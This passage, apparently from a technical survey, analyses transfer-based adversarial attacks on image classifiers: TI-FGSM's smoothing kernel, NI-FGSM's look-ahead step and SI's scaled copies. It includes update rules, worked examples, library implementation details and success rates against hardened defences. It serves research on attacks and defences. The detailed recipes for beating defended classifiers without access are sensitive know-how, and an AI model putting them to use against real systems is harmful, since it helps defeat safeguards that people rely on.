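Suppose the loss is very sensitive to one pixel at the edge of a dog's ear, in column 100. If the picture moves five columns to the right, the ear's edge moves to column 105, and in an invariant network the large gradient entry moves with it. Shifting the gradient back, as step 2 requires, returns the entry to column 100. All 225 copies are then identical, so their weighted average is the original gradient, unsmoothed. Under step 3, the large entry stays in column 100 when the picture moves, and the shift back puts it in column 95. Averaging over all the shifts therefore spreads the entry across a patch of 15 by 15 pixels.

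If a network were exactly invariant, then, all the smoothing in TI-FGSM would come from the approximation and none from the objective. Real networks are only partly invariant, so an attack that used 225 shifted copies of the image would do some averaging, though probably not the same averaging as the kernel. Dong and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two attacks, or even the cosine similarity between D(Tᵢⱼ(x)) and D(x). *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents an attack that does transform its inputs, including by randomly changing their position, and uses them as an ensemble.

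None of this means that the smoothing fails. It means that the results must support the method, because the derivation doesn't.

### Three kernels

Dong and colleagues reasoned that larger shifts should count for less, since the finished image has to work unshifted. They compared three kernels, and scaled each so that its weights add up to 1:

- Uniform: every weight is 1/(2k + 1)².
- Linear: each weight is proportional to (1 − |i|/(k + 1)) · (1 − |j|/(k + 1)), so it falls in a straight line along each axis.
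- Gaussian: each weight is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)), a bell curve whose width depends on σ.

The uniform kernel ignores their principle and serves as a comparison.

The paper's formula for σ doesn't match its explanation. It sets σ = k/√3 and explains that this makes the kernel's radius, k, equal to 3σ. That would require σ = k/3. With σ = k/√3, the radius is about 1.7σ. The published conference version by Dong and colleagues has the same formula and explanation, and their conference poster gives no value for σ.

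Later code from Tsinghua University, where the attack was developed, follows the explanation rather than the printed formula. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.tta*, part of the machine-learning group's attack library, builds a Gaussian kernel that runs from −3 to +3 standard deviations. For a kernel 15 pixels long, this gives σ = 7/3, or about 2.33 pixels, while the printed formula gives about 4.04. The library's documentation, THU-ML's *ares.attack package*, lists the same kernel type, length and range as the defaults for TI-FGSM. This makes it more likely that σ = k/3 was intended, but it doesn't prove which value the original experiments used.

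The kernels differ considerably. The table compares them at length 15 (k = 7). The last two columns give the weight at a distance along one axis as a share of the centre weight.

| Kernel | Weight at the centre | 3 pixels away | 7 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear | 1.6% | 63% | 13% |
| Gaussian, σ = k/√3 | 1.1% | 76% | 22% |
| Gaussian, σ = k/3 | 2.9% | 44% | 1% |

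The paper's formula makes the Gaussian kernel slightly wider than the linear one, while the library's version is clearly narrower. An implementation based only on the paper therefore smooths the gradient more than the library does.

### The update rule and a small example

TI-FGSM changes one term of FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y))

The iterated version convolves the gradient at every step:

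xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))

An attacker can combine TI-FGSM with momentum by adding the smoothed gradient to the running total instead of the raw one. The attacker can also combine it with DIM by computing the gradient on a resized and padded image and then smoothing it. The method works with any attack that uses gradients.

The smoothing has to come before the sign step. Averaging shrinks many of the gradient's entries, but the sign function then sets each nonzero entry to ±1, so the perturbation still uses the full budget ε. Smoothing the finished perturbation would leave many pixel values well below ε.

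In a one-dimensional example with six pixels, the surrogate's gradient is (2, −1, 3, −4, −1, −3) and the kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the linear kernel for k = 1. Missing neighbours at the two ends count as zeros.

| Position | Gradient | Sign used by FGSM | Smoothed gradient | Sign used by TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + | 0.75 | + |
| 2 | −1 | − | 0.75 | + |
| 3 | 3 | + | 0.25 | + |
| 4 | −4 | − | −1.5 | − |
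| 5 | −1 | − | −2.25 | − |
| 6 | −3 | − | −1.75 | − |

The second smoothed value, for example, is 2/4 − 1/2 + 3/4 = 0.75. It is positive because the small negative entry sits between two larger positive ones. FGSM's perturbation changes sign three times along the row, while TI-FGSM's changes sign once. Both methods change every value by the full ε.

If the surrogate's loss is linear, FGSM raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is 14ε here. TI-FGSM raises it by 12ε because the changed sign moves position 2 the wrong way. No perturbation within the budget can raise a linear loss more than FGSM does, so smoothing either lowers the predicted rise or leaves it the same.

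Suppose a target model has the same gradient, shifted by one position. The next table gives the predicted rise in the target's loss, in multiples of ε.

| Gradient of the model under attack | FGSM | TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the surrogate's: (2, −1, 3, −4, −1, −3) | +14 | +12 |
| Displaced to the right: (0, 2, −1, 3, −4, −1) | −1 | +3 |
| Displaced to the left: (−1, 3, −4, −1, −3, 0) | −4 | +2 |
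| Average, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 | +5.75 | +7.25 |

FGSM's perturbation lowers the loss of both displaced models, so it makes them slightly more confident in the right answer. TI-FGSM's perturbation raises the loss in all three cases.

The result in the last row holds in general. For a linear loss, the sign of W ∗ D(x) is the perturbation that maximises the weighted average rise in loss over shifted copies of the surrogate's gradient. This gives a reason to use the kernel without relying on step 3. TI-FGSM is the best single step against a target whose gradient resembles the surrogate's but is shifted by a few pixels in an unknown direction.

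This explanation is narrower than the one about image regions. A kernel of length 15 reaches seven pixels in each direction, about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image. If the surrogate relies on a dog's muzzle and the target model relies on its ears, the two regions may be 60 pixels apart, too far for the kernel to carry information from one to the other. The kernel can only make the gradient's signs more consistent within each region.

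### Averaging neighbours instead of copies

TI-FGSM averages neighbouring entries of one gradient, whereas methods that use noisy copies or momentum average several gradients entry by entry. It succeeds under similar conditions to those methods, in that the part of the gradient shared with the target must vary slowly from pixel to pixel and the part specific to the surrogate must vary quickly.

If both conditions held perfectly, the gain would be large. If the specific parts were independent from one pixel to the next, a linear kernel of length 15 would reduce their standard deviation to about 8% of its original size, as if the attacker had averaged some 140 independent copies. In practice neighbouring entries are related, so the reduction is smaller. The kernel is also a low-pass filter, so it cancels useful signal along with the noise where the shared part alternates from pixel to pixel.

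The 2019 paper never describes the problem as overfitting, but later authors do. *Transferable adversarial attack based on integrated gradients* puts TI among the smoothing methods that aim to avoid overfitting to the surrogate's decision surface, and groups it with attacks that combine gradients from several points on that surface. Combining gradients from several points fits TI's objective, which uses shifted copies of the image, but not the attack people run, which computes one gradient at one point per step.

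### Kernel shape and length

The experiments followed the usual test, with DIM's transformation probability set to 0.7. The eight defences were three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, the top three entries in the 2017 competition, JPEG compression, and total variance minimisation, which reconstructs a smoother version of the image before classification.

Dong and colleagues first compared the kernel shapes, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The table gives the average success rate over the eight defences, calculated from their results.

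| Attack | No kernel | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 26.8% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| DIM | 19.7% | 29.8% | 40.0% | 41.1% |

Even the uniform kernel adds 10 points or more to each attack. Giving less weight to larger shifts helps further, most clearly for DIM. The choice between linear and Gaussian kernels matters much less. The linear kernel did better against all eight defences in the one-step attack, while the Gaussian did slightly better with DIM. The rest of the paper uses the Gaussian.

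Next they varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1 to 21 pixels in steps of two, and tested the resulting images on five of the defences. A kernel of length 1 leaves the gradient unchanged. The success rate rose with length and levelled off after about 15, so they chose a 15 by 15 kernel. Because σ grows in proportion to the length k, longer kernels also smoothed more strongly at the centre.

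All five defences used to choose the kernel length also appear in the final results, so the choice wasn't independent of the evaluation. The plateau suggests this matters little, because any length from 15 to 21 would have given similar scores. The gain is also too large for tuning a single number to explain most of it.

### Results from a single surrogate

The next table gives the results with Inception v3 as the surrogate and the 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel.

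| Defence | FGSM | TI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened Inception v3 (three-model ensemble) | 15.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Hardened Inception v3 (four-model ensemble) | 14.7% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 47.1% |
| Hardened Inception ResNet v2 | 7.0% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 37.4% |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 2.1% | 18.4% | 9.7% | 38.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.5% | 19.8% | 13.3% | 36.8% |
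| JPEG compression | 19.9% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| Total variance minimisation | 18.8% | 30.7% | 24.4% | 44.2% |
| Third-place competition entry | 9.8% | 24.5% | 18.0% | 41.4% |
| Average | 11.8% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 41.1% |

Smoothing roughly doubles the average in both cases. It adds 13 points to FGSM and 21 to DIM, so smoothing and DIM probably correct different errors. DIM varies the size and position of the whole picture from step to step, while the kernel makes neighbouring pixel values change together.

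Without smoothing, both attacks succeeded least often against the denoiser and most often against JPEG compression. Smoothing helped most against the denoiser. It raised DIM's success rate by almost 29 points there, but by only 6 points against JPEG compression.

The result also holds for surrogates other than Inception v3. Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with each of the other three undefended networks as the surrogate, using FGSM, MI-FGSM and DIM. The smoothed version did better in all 96 combinations of surrogate, attack and defence, mostly by 5 to 30 points. The best single surrogate was Inception ResNet v2, from which TI-DIM averaged 61%, against 37% for plain DIM. The choice of surrogate matters about as much as the kernel, since TI-DIM from Inception v3 is only about 4 points better on average than plain DIM from Inception ResNet v2.

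All these results use a limit on the largest change to any pixel value. Dong and colleagues also tried limiting the overall length of the perturbation, and the kernel generally helped less in that case.

### Results from four surrogates

The paper's best-known figure comes from attacking all four undefended networks together. The averages over the eight defences were as follows.

| Attack | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
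|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21% | 36% |
| MI-FGSM | 46% | 73% |
| DIM | 62% | 82% |

Adding surrogates and smoothing the gradient are both ways to reduce overfitting, but their benefits don't seem to overlap much. With four surrogates, smoothing added about as much to DIM as it did with Inception v3 alone (20 points against 21), and nearly twice as much to MI-FGSM (27 against 15). A kernel can remove errors in fine detail even when all four networks share them, which averaging over the networks can't do.

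Smoothing also made success rates more even across defences. DIM's success rate ranged from 46% against hardened Inception ResNet v2 to 83% against JPEG compression, while TI-DIM's ranged from 78% to 85%. The rate against JPEG compression rose by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement came from defences that had resisted DIM better.

TI-DIM misled these eight defences about four times in five, with no access to the defended model and no knowledge of the defence. The earlier attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had defeated six of nine defences completely and a seventh partially, and all seven relied on hiding or distorting their gradients. Those attacks used access to the models, so a defender could still reply that real attackers seldom have it and that the defence resists adversarial images made on other models. The TI-DIM scores are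 evidence against the claim of resistance. Dong and colleagues concluded that the defences were unfit for real applications, and proposed the attack as a benchmark for new ones. Their conclusion depends on the budget of 16, which is generous to the attacker.

### The cost on the surrogate and on undefended models

As expected from the example with six pixel values, smoothing weakened the one-step attack on the surrogate itself. On Inception v3, the success rate fell from 79.6% with FGSM to 75.4% with TI-FGSM. On the other three surrogates, it fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 points. Success rates for the iterated attacks barely changed, because ten steps are enough to mislead the surrogate nearly every time, even with a smoothed gradient. With momentum, for instance, the rate on Inception v3 was 97.8% without the kernel and 97.9% with it.

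However, Dong and colleagues obtained these figures with a 7 by 7 kernel, not the 15 by 15 one they used against defences. They chose the smaller kernel for undefended models because they believed these models rely on similar regions. They give no surrogate scores for the larger kernel, which probably reduces the one-step attack's success more. In the main text they write that smoothing preserves success on the surrogate and on other undefended models, but their evidence for this comes from the smaller kernel.

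Even with the smaller kernel, the benefit on undefended targets was uneven. Among the four networks that served as both surrogate and target, adding the kernel to DIM changed the success rate by between −3.9 and +2.8 points, averaging close to zero. On two other networks that served only as targets, VGG-16 and an older version of ResNet-152, it added 8 to 12 points whichever surrogate was used. Dong and colleagues don't explain the difference. Similar regions can't fully explain it, because on that account the kernel should do little for any undefended target.

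An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended therefore has to guess the kernel length. A wrong guess could make the attack much less effective in either case, although the paper never tests the same kernel on both defended and undefended models.

How well TI does relative to DIM depends on the target model. Shu, Tu and Liu (2026), in *Spatial-frequency collaborative adversarial example generation method based on class activation mapping*, tested the two attacks separately, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. On the undefended Inception v4, TI succeeded 51.6% of the time and DIM 73.3%. On a hardened Inception v3, they were almost level, at 31.8% and 31.2%. In the 2019 tests on the same kind of hardened network, smoothing with momentum succeeded 35.8% of the time and DIM 24.2%. The smaller lead in the 2026 tests may be due to different settings, including the kernel length.

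## 2019 to 2020: scaled copies and a look-ahead step (SI-NI-FGSM)

TI-FGSM computes one gradient at each step and smooths it. Later in 2019, Lin and colleagues introduced two independent changes. The scale-invariant method (SI), which works with any gradient attack, returns to averaging several gradients, computed on copies of the image with reduced pixel values. NI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with a look-ahead step that moves the point at which the attack computes its gradients. The step comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a method for training models. SI-NI-FGSM combines SI and NI-FGSM.

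Both ideas come from the analogy with model training. NI is meant to be a better optimiser, and SI approximates the effect of using more surrogates without training any.

### NI-FGSM: a gradient from further ahead

MI-FGSM moves the image according to a running total of past gradients. After a few steps the old total usually outweighs any single new gradient, so most of the next move is settled before the attack computes anything. Nesterov's method makes use of this. It first jumps ahead along the old total, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to correct the total:

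x̂ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x̂ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x̂ₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) }

NI-FGSM uses the same step size α, decay factor μ and running total g as MI-FGSM. It differs only in computing the gradient at the look-ahead point x̂ₜ instead of the current image xₜ. The attack still takes its step from xₜ. Each step needs only one gradient, so the look-ahead adds almost no computation.

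Suppose one pixel value is d levels above its original value and its normalised gradient is 5 − d. The loss rises as d increases to 5, then falls as d increases further. With μ = 1 and steps of 1.6, the two attacks move the value as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d with MI-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
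| d with NI-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

MI-FGSM passes the peak at step 4 and keeps going because its total is still strongly positive. NI-FGSM computes its second gradient at d = 9.6, well beyond the peak, where the gradient is −4.6. This cuts the total from 5 to 0.4, and the value then stays close to the peak.

Lin and colleagues argue that the images transfer better because looking ahead helps the attack escape poor local maxima. In the example, the look-ahead does nearly the opposite, slowing the value down and keeping it near the surrogate's peak. This helps if the target's loss peaks in the same place, but if only the surrogate has that peak, MI-FGSM's overshoot might be better. The example doesn't refute the argument, because a single value with a single peak can't show an escape from one peak to another. Still, converging faster on the surrogate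 doesn't by itself reduce overfitting to it.

### How far ahead the attack looks

The length of the jump depends on how the attack normalises the gradient. The formula divides the gradient by its L1 norm, so the absolute values of its 268,203 entries add up to 1 and average about 0.0000037. With a step size of 1.6, the average jump is 0.000006 of a pixel level.

Dividing by the mean absolute value of the entries would make every jump 268,203 times longer. The next table gives the average jump per pixel value, in levels on the 0 to 255 scale, with μ = 1.

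| Point in the attack | Dividing by the L1 norm | Dividing by the mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.000006 | 1.6 |
| Step 10, if the nine earlier gradients are unrelated | about 0.00002 | about 5 |
| Step 10, if the nine earlier gradients are identical | 0.00005 | 14.4 |

The first step has no look-ahead in either case, because the running total starts at zero.

MI-FGSM uses only the sign of the running total, which a constant factor doesn't change, so the choice of normalization doesn't affect it. But NI-FGSM adds the total itself to the image. With the L1 norm, the look-ahead point is practically identical to the current image, so the published formula, taken literally, amounts to MI-FGSM. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and are stored in the usual 32-bit format, adding a first jump of average size to a value above one half changes nothing, because the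 jump is smaller than the rounding error.

The published results probably come from the longer jump. Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, includes a modified version of the original SI-NI-FGSM release. This version and the library's separate implementation of NI-FGSM both divide by the mean absolute value, which is strong but indirect evidence that the original code does too.

THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.si_ni_fgsm* follows the paper more literally, which results in a different attack. It divides the gradient by its true L1 norm, so the look-ahead has almost no effect. By default, it also uses only the unscaled copy of the image. With these settings, the function is effectively MI-FGSM.

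In ordinary Nesterov optimisation, the look-ahead jump covers most of the distance that the optimiser is about to move. In NI-FGSM, the sign function fixes the actual step at 1.6 levels, but the jump grows with the running total of gradients, so late in the attack it can be several times as long as the step. The jump also differs between pixel values. A pixel value whose gradient is ten times the average jumps 16 levels at step 2, which equals the whole budget. Torchattacks clips the adversarial image after each step but doesn't clip the look-ahead point, so the attack can compute gradients on images well outside the budget or outside the range of valid pixel values.

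Successive gradients come from points further apart, which may help transfer in a way the Nesterov argument doesn't cover. The errors specific to the surrogate may differ more from step to step, so more of them would cancel in the running total. No experiment in the paper separates this effect from the look-ahead's correction.

Lin and colleagues compared NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM directly, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and between 4 and 16 iterations. NI-FGSM transferred better at the same number of iterations and needed fewer iterations to match MI-FGSM's success rate. Both attacks require the same amount of computation per iteration, so the comparison is fair and shows that the look-ahead helps somewhat.

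### SI: what "scale" means

SI scales a picture by dividing every pixel value by the same number, although scaling in image processing usually means changing a picture's size. SI keeps the picture's width and height and leaves every object in place, whereas DIM resizes the picture and moves it within a frame.

The attack uses m copies of the image, normally five:

Sᵢ(x) = x / 2ⁱ,  for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

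The divisors are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the first copy is the image itself. The attack looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss over all the copies:

maximise (1/m) · Σᵢ J(x′ / 2ⁱ, y)  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Lin and colleagues justify the copies with two definitions. A *loss-preserving transformation* is a change T to the input that leaves the loss nearly the same for any image, so that J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y). *Model augmentation* means using such a transformation to derive a new model from an existing one:

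f′(x) = f(T(x))

The new model f′ transforms its input and then runs the old network f, so it needs no training. Attacking five scaled copies on one network is the same as attacking five models that share weights but dim their input by different amounts. For an ordinary ensemble, the attacker first has to train or find several networks.

### Dimming or loss of contrast

The effect of dividing pixel values by two depends on which colour zero stands for, and this varies between software libraries. If values run from 0 to 1, zero is black, and dividing darkens the picture. If they run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, and dividing pulls every colour towards grey, which reduces contrast but keeps brightness roughly the same.

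The table follows one fairly bright pixel value, 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Divisor | Result if zero is black | Result if zero is mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 164 |
| 4 | 50 | 146 |
| 8 | 25 | 137 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 132 |

A third common format subtracts the average colour of the training pictures and divides by their standard deviation. Scaling after that step moves the picture towards the average colour, which is close to mid-grey for ImageNet.

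The Inception networks in the original experiments conventionally take inputs from −1 to 1, so the scaled copies there were probably low-contrast pictures. Torchattacks requires images from 0 to 1 and divides them in that format, which makes its copies dark. The fifth copy is nearly uniform grey in the first format and nearly black in the second, and a network may respond quite differently to the two. Two researchers who both run the attack with five copies can therefore average over different sets of pictures, and the loss may be stable across copies in one format but not in the other.

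Dividing also shrinks the perturbation, so a change of 16 levels in the image becomes a change of 1 level in the fifth copy. The perturbation stays the same size relative to the picture's contrast. The surrogate's sensitivity to such faint patterns determines how much the copy contributes.

### Testing the scale-invariance claim

To check whether scaling preserves the loss, Lin and colleagues multiplied 1,000 ImageNet images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0, in steps of 0.1. They fed these to four undefended networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-101) and plotted the average loss at each factor. The loss was stable from 0.1 to 1.3, so they treated the networks as scale-invariant in that range.

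Four of the five copies, with factors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, fall within the tested range, but the fifth, at 0.0625, is below it. The loss must rise steeply somewhere below 0.1, because at a factor of zero all pictures become the same blank image and the network must give them all the same answer. If the 1,000 pictures are spread evenly over 1,000 categories, the average loss on that blank image is at least the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, whereas a confidently recognised picture has a loss near 0.1. The test doesn't show whether the loss at 0.0625 is still close to its normal value or already much higher.

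The test also shows only that the average loss over 1,000 images stays nearly the same, while the definition requires this for any image. Those images were unaltered, whereas after the first step the attack scales images that are already partly adversarial. The loss on an image close to a decision boundary may well change more when scaling lowers its contrast.

It is also unclear why the networks behave this way. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know, but suggest that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, may be responsible. In its simple form, this explanation is unlikely. During training, the layer computes the range from the pictures it is currently processing, so it would largely cancel a change of scale that affected them all. In normal use, including during an attack, it applies fixed values stored from training. Halving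 the input then halves the signal reaching the first such layer, and the layer doesn't restore it. Another possibility is that many networks train on pictures with randomly altered brightness and contrast, which would teach them to tolerate moderate changes.

### The gradient of a scaled copy

The attack changes the original pixels, so it needs the gradient with respect to those and not with respect to the scaled copy. As before, let D(x) stand for the gradient of the loss at picture x. By the chain rule,

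∇ₓJ(x / 2ⁱ, y) = (1/2ⁱ) · D(x / 2ⁱ)

The factor 1/2ⁱ appears because raising an original pixel by one level raises the scaled pixel by only 1/2ⁱ of a level. The average gradient over five copies is

(1/5) · [ D(x) + (1/2) · D(x/2) + (1/4) · D(x/4) + (1/8) · D(x/8) + (1/16) · D(x/16) ]

If the five gradients D were equally large, the unscaled image would supply 52% of the total weight, and the four scaled copies would supply 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. Even if the parts specific to the surrogate were independent from copy to copy, this weighted average would reduce them only as much as an equally weighted average of about 2.8 copies.

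But the gradients probably aren't equally large. Suppose the network were exactly scale-invariant, so that J(x/2ⁱ, y) = J(x, y) for every picture. Differentiating both sides gives

(1/2ⁱ) · D(x/2ⁱ) = D(x)

In that case the gradient at the fifth copy is 16 times as large as the gradient at the original, and the chain-rule factor cancels the difference exactly. All five terms in the average are the same, so the attack computes five gradients but gets the same result as using the original alone.

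TI has the same paradox, but with different consequences. TI uses an approximation to avoid computing the extra gradients. SI computes the gradient at every scaled copy, so it optimises its stated objective directly, and departures from invariance introduce no error. The copies add new information only because the network is not perfectly scale-invariant.

To be useful, a scaled copy must have a different gradient from the original, and the network must still recognise the picture. A stable loss, which the loss-preserving condition requires, is evidence only that the network still recognises the picture. Testing whether the gradients differ would mean comparing them directly, for example by their cosine similarity with one another and with the gradient of a target model. Lin and colleagues report no such measurement and base their case for SI on the success rates.

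An implementation can omit the factor 1/2ⁱ by accident. Torchattacks differentiates with respect to the unscaled image, as the algorithm requires. THU-ML differentiates with respect to each scaled copy and adds the results without the factor, so the fifth copy counts 16 times as much relative to the first as it should. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradients D at the five copies are 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1. With the factors, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625, or about 2.06, and the attack raises the value. Without them, the sum is −1, and the attack lowers it. The omission also gives more weight to the untested fifth copy, whose influence in the correct version may be slight unless its gradient is unusually large.

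### The combined attack, line by line

SI-NI-FGSM puts the scaled copies inside the Nesterov loop:

1. Set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Start from the original image and set the running total g to zero.
2. Jump ahead from the current image to x̂ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ.
3. Divide x̂ₜ by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to make five copies.
4. Run the surrogate on each copy, compute the loss on the correct label, and carry the gradient back to the unscaled pixels.
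5. Average the five gradients.
6. Divide the average by its L1 norm and add it to μ · gₜ, which gives gₜ₊₁.
7. Move every pixel value of xₜ up or down by α, according to the sign of gₜ₊₁, and clip the result to the budget and the valid range.
8. Return to line 2, until the attack has taken T steps.

Line 3 makes the copies from the look-ahead point, not the current image. Line 6 normalises the gradient once, after averaging. If the attack instead normalised each copy's gradient in line 4, all five would count equally and the 1/2ⁱ factors would have no effect.

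The attack combines easily with earlier ones because each method changes a different line. To add DIM, the attacker randomly resizes and pads each copy in line 4 before running the surrogate. To add TI, the attacker smooths the averaged gradient with the kernel W between lines 5 and 6. Smoothing before averaging would give the same result, since both operations are linear. With several surrogates, the attacker runs all of them on each copy in line 4 and combines their outputs. Lin and colleagues call the full combination SI-NI-TI-DIM.

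### The price of the copies

Five copies require five forward and backward passes through the surrogate at every step. A ten-step attack therefore computes 50 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM or TI-FGSM. With four surrogates, the full combination computes 200, compared with 40 for TI-DIM.

The number of steps in the original experiments is uncertain, because the stated 16 iterations don't fit the step size of 1.6 and the budget of 16. If the experiments used 16 steps of 1.6, the steps could add up to 25.6, so a pixel value could reach its limit after ten steps in the same direction and have six left in which to reverse. SI would also have needed 80 gradients per image. The mistake is probably in the number of iterations, since Lin and colleagues otherwise followed the settings of the earlier momentum paper. The uncertainty doesn't bias comparisons within the paper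 as long as every attack used the same schedule, but it adds some doubt to comparisons with other papers.

Whatever the schedule, the comparisons give each attack the same number of steps but not necessarily the same number of gradients, whereas Wu and colleagues tested noisy copies with equal computation.

### Results with one surrogate

The table shows success rates from Inception v3 to the undefended Inception v4.

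| Attack | Gradients per step | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 20.7% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 52.6% |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 5 | 76.0% |

SI-NI-FGSM succeeds almost four times as often as I-FGSM. Both new attacks also misled the surrogate every time, so the better transfer didn't visibly reduce their success on it.

Of the 55 points between the first and last rows, 32 come from replacing I-FGSM with NI-FGSM, mostly because of momentum rather than the look-ahead. In the 2017 experiments by Dong and colleagues, with the same surrogate, target and budget, momentum alone added 26 points, bringing the success rate to 48.8%. By this comparison, the look-ahead adds about four to six points. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different images and perhaps different numbers of steps. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) also reports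 a much smaller gain from the look-ahead than from momentum, with average success rates of 36.1% for I-FGSM, 55.6% for MI-FGSM and 57.4% for NI-FGSM.

The remaining 23 points come from the scaled copies, which require five times the computation. The extra computation alone can't explain the gain, because five identical copies would require just as much and would reproduce NI-FGSM exactly. Using the extra gradients for more steps isn't a reliable alternative, since the original momentum attack gained little from additional steps and plain I-FGSM often got worse.

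The experiments don't show whether scaling is a better use of the extra gradients than some other change to the image. Wu and colleagues gained 21 points by adding 20 noisy copies to a momentum attack, which is close to SI's gain, though they used four times as many copies and different networks and settings. Running the same attack with five scaled copies and then with five noisy, shifted or resized copies would settle this, but Lin and colleagues didn't do so. Part of SI's gain in their results may therefore come from averaging in general.

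Attacks crafted on a single surrogate still had limited success against hardened networks. Against three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, NI-FGSM from Inception v3 succeeded on roughly 13% of images at most. Adding the scaled copies more than doubled its success rates, but the highest was still only around 30%. The look-ahead step seems to contribute little here, since MI-FGSM, which lacks that step, had reached 15.2% in the 2017 tests against networks of the same kind.

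### Results with all the methods together

The paper's strongest results come from attacking four undefended networks at once with SI-NI-TI-DIM. The resulting images misled the three hardened networks 93.5% of the time on average, with a lowest rate of about 90%. Images made with TI-DIM on the same four surrogates averaged about 80%.

Lin and colleagues also tried the images on six other defences, including the three leading entries of the 2017 competition. On average, SI-NI-TI-DIM images misled these defences 90.3% of the time and TI-DIM images 75.6%. Plain MI-FGSM images from the same surrogates had misled the competition's winning denoiser only 36.9% of the time, but with all the additions, most images misled it.

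The 15-point gap between TI-DIM and the full combination measures the effect of SI and NI more cleanly than the comparison with I-FGSM, because TI-DIM already includes momentum. The gap reflects the look-ahead, the scaled copies and the fivefold computation. Judging by the results with one surrogate, the copies probably account for most of it. The paper always adds SI and NI to the earlier attacks as a pair, so its tables don't show exactly how much each contributes.

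The TI-DIM baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because the experiments used a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel for TI, the size Dong and colleagues had chosen for undefended targets. With their 15 by 15 kernel, TI-DIM had averaged 82% over eight defences, although the two sets of defences overlap only partly. A larger kernel might have narrowed the gap by improving TI-DIM, but it might equally have improved SI-NI-TI-DIM, which had less room to gain.

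The success rate on the hardened networks rose from at most about 30% with SI-NI-FGSM on one surrogate to more than 90% with everything combined. Most of the rise came from the additional surrogates, the kernel and the random resizing. The 93.5% figure shows that these defences were weak against a well-equipped attacker who had no access to them, but it is little evidence of how well SI or NI works alone.

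## 2018 to 2025: the kernel as a low-pass filter

The derivation of TI-FGSM doesn't explain why the kernel works, because averaging over shifted copies wouldn't smooth the gradient if the network were exactly translation-invariant. A simpler explanation is that the kernel removes fine detail from the gradient, and that perturbations with less fine detail transfer better to defended models. Testing this explanation requires a measure of how fine a pattern is.

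### Spatial frequency and the Gaussian kernel

Spatial frequency is the number of complete waves per pixel along a line across an image. A pattern that repeats every 12 pixels has a frequency of 1/12, or about 0.083. The finest possible pattern alternates from one pixel to the next and has a frequency of 0.5. Any grid of numbers, including a gradient, is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum gives the strength of each. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry sharp edges, texture and noise.

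Convolution with a symmetric kernel changes a wave's height but not its length. Take the wave cos(2πfx) along a row of pixels, and replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours:

Σⱼ Wⱼ · cos(2πf(x + j)) = H(f) · cos(2πfx),  where H(f) = Σⱼ Wⱼ · cos(2πfj)

The sine terms cancel because neighbours at equal distances to the left and right have equal weights. The kernel therefore multiplies each wave in the gradient by its own factor, H(f). For a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ, the factor is very nearly

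H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The factor is 1 at frequency zero and falls quickly as the frequency rises, so the kernel is a low-pass filter. The same formula holds in two dimensions, with f measured along the wave's direction.

The kernel halves a wave's amplitude when 2π²σ²f² = ln 2, which gives f ≈ 0.187/σ. The two readings of the 2019 paper's kernel put σ at 2.33 or 4.04 pixels, so the waves whose amplitude is halved are about 12 or 22 pixels long, respectively.

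| Wavelength in pixels | Amplitude kept, σ = 2.33 | Amplitude kept, σ = 4.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 19% | 1% |
| 12 | 47% | 11% |
| 16 | 66% | 28% |
| 24 | 83% | 57% |
| 32 | 90% | 73% |
| 64 | 97% | 92% |

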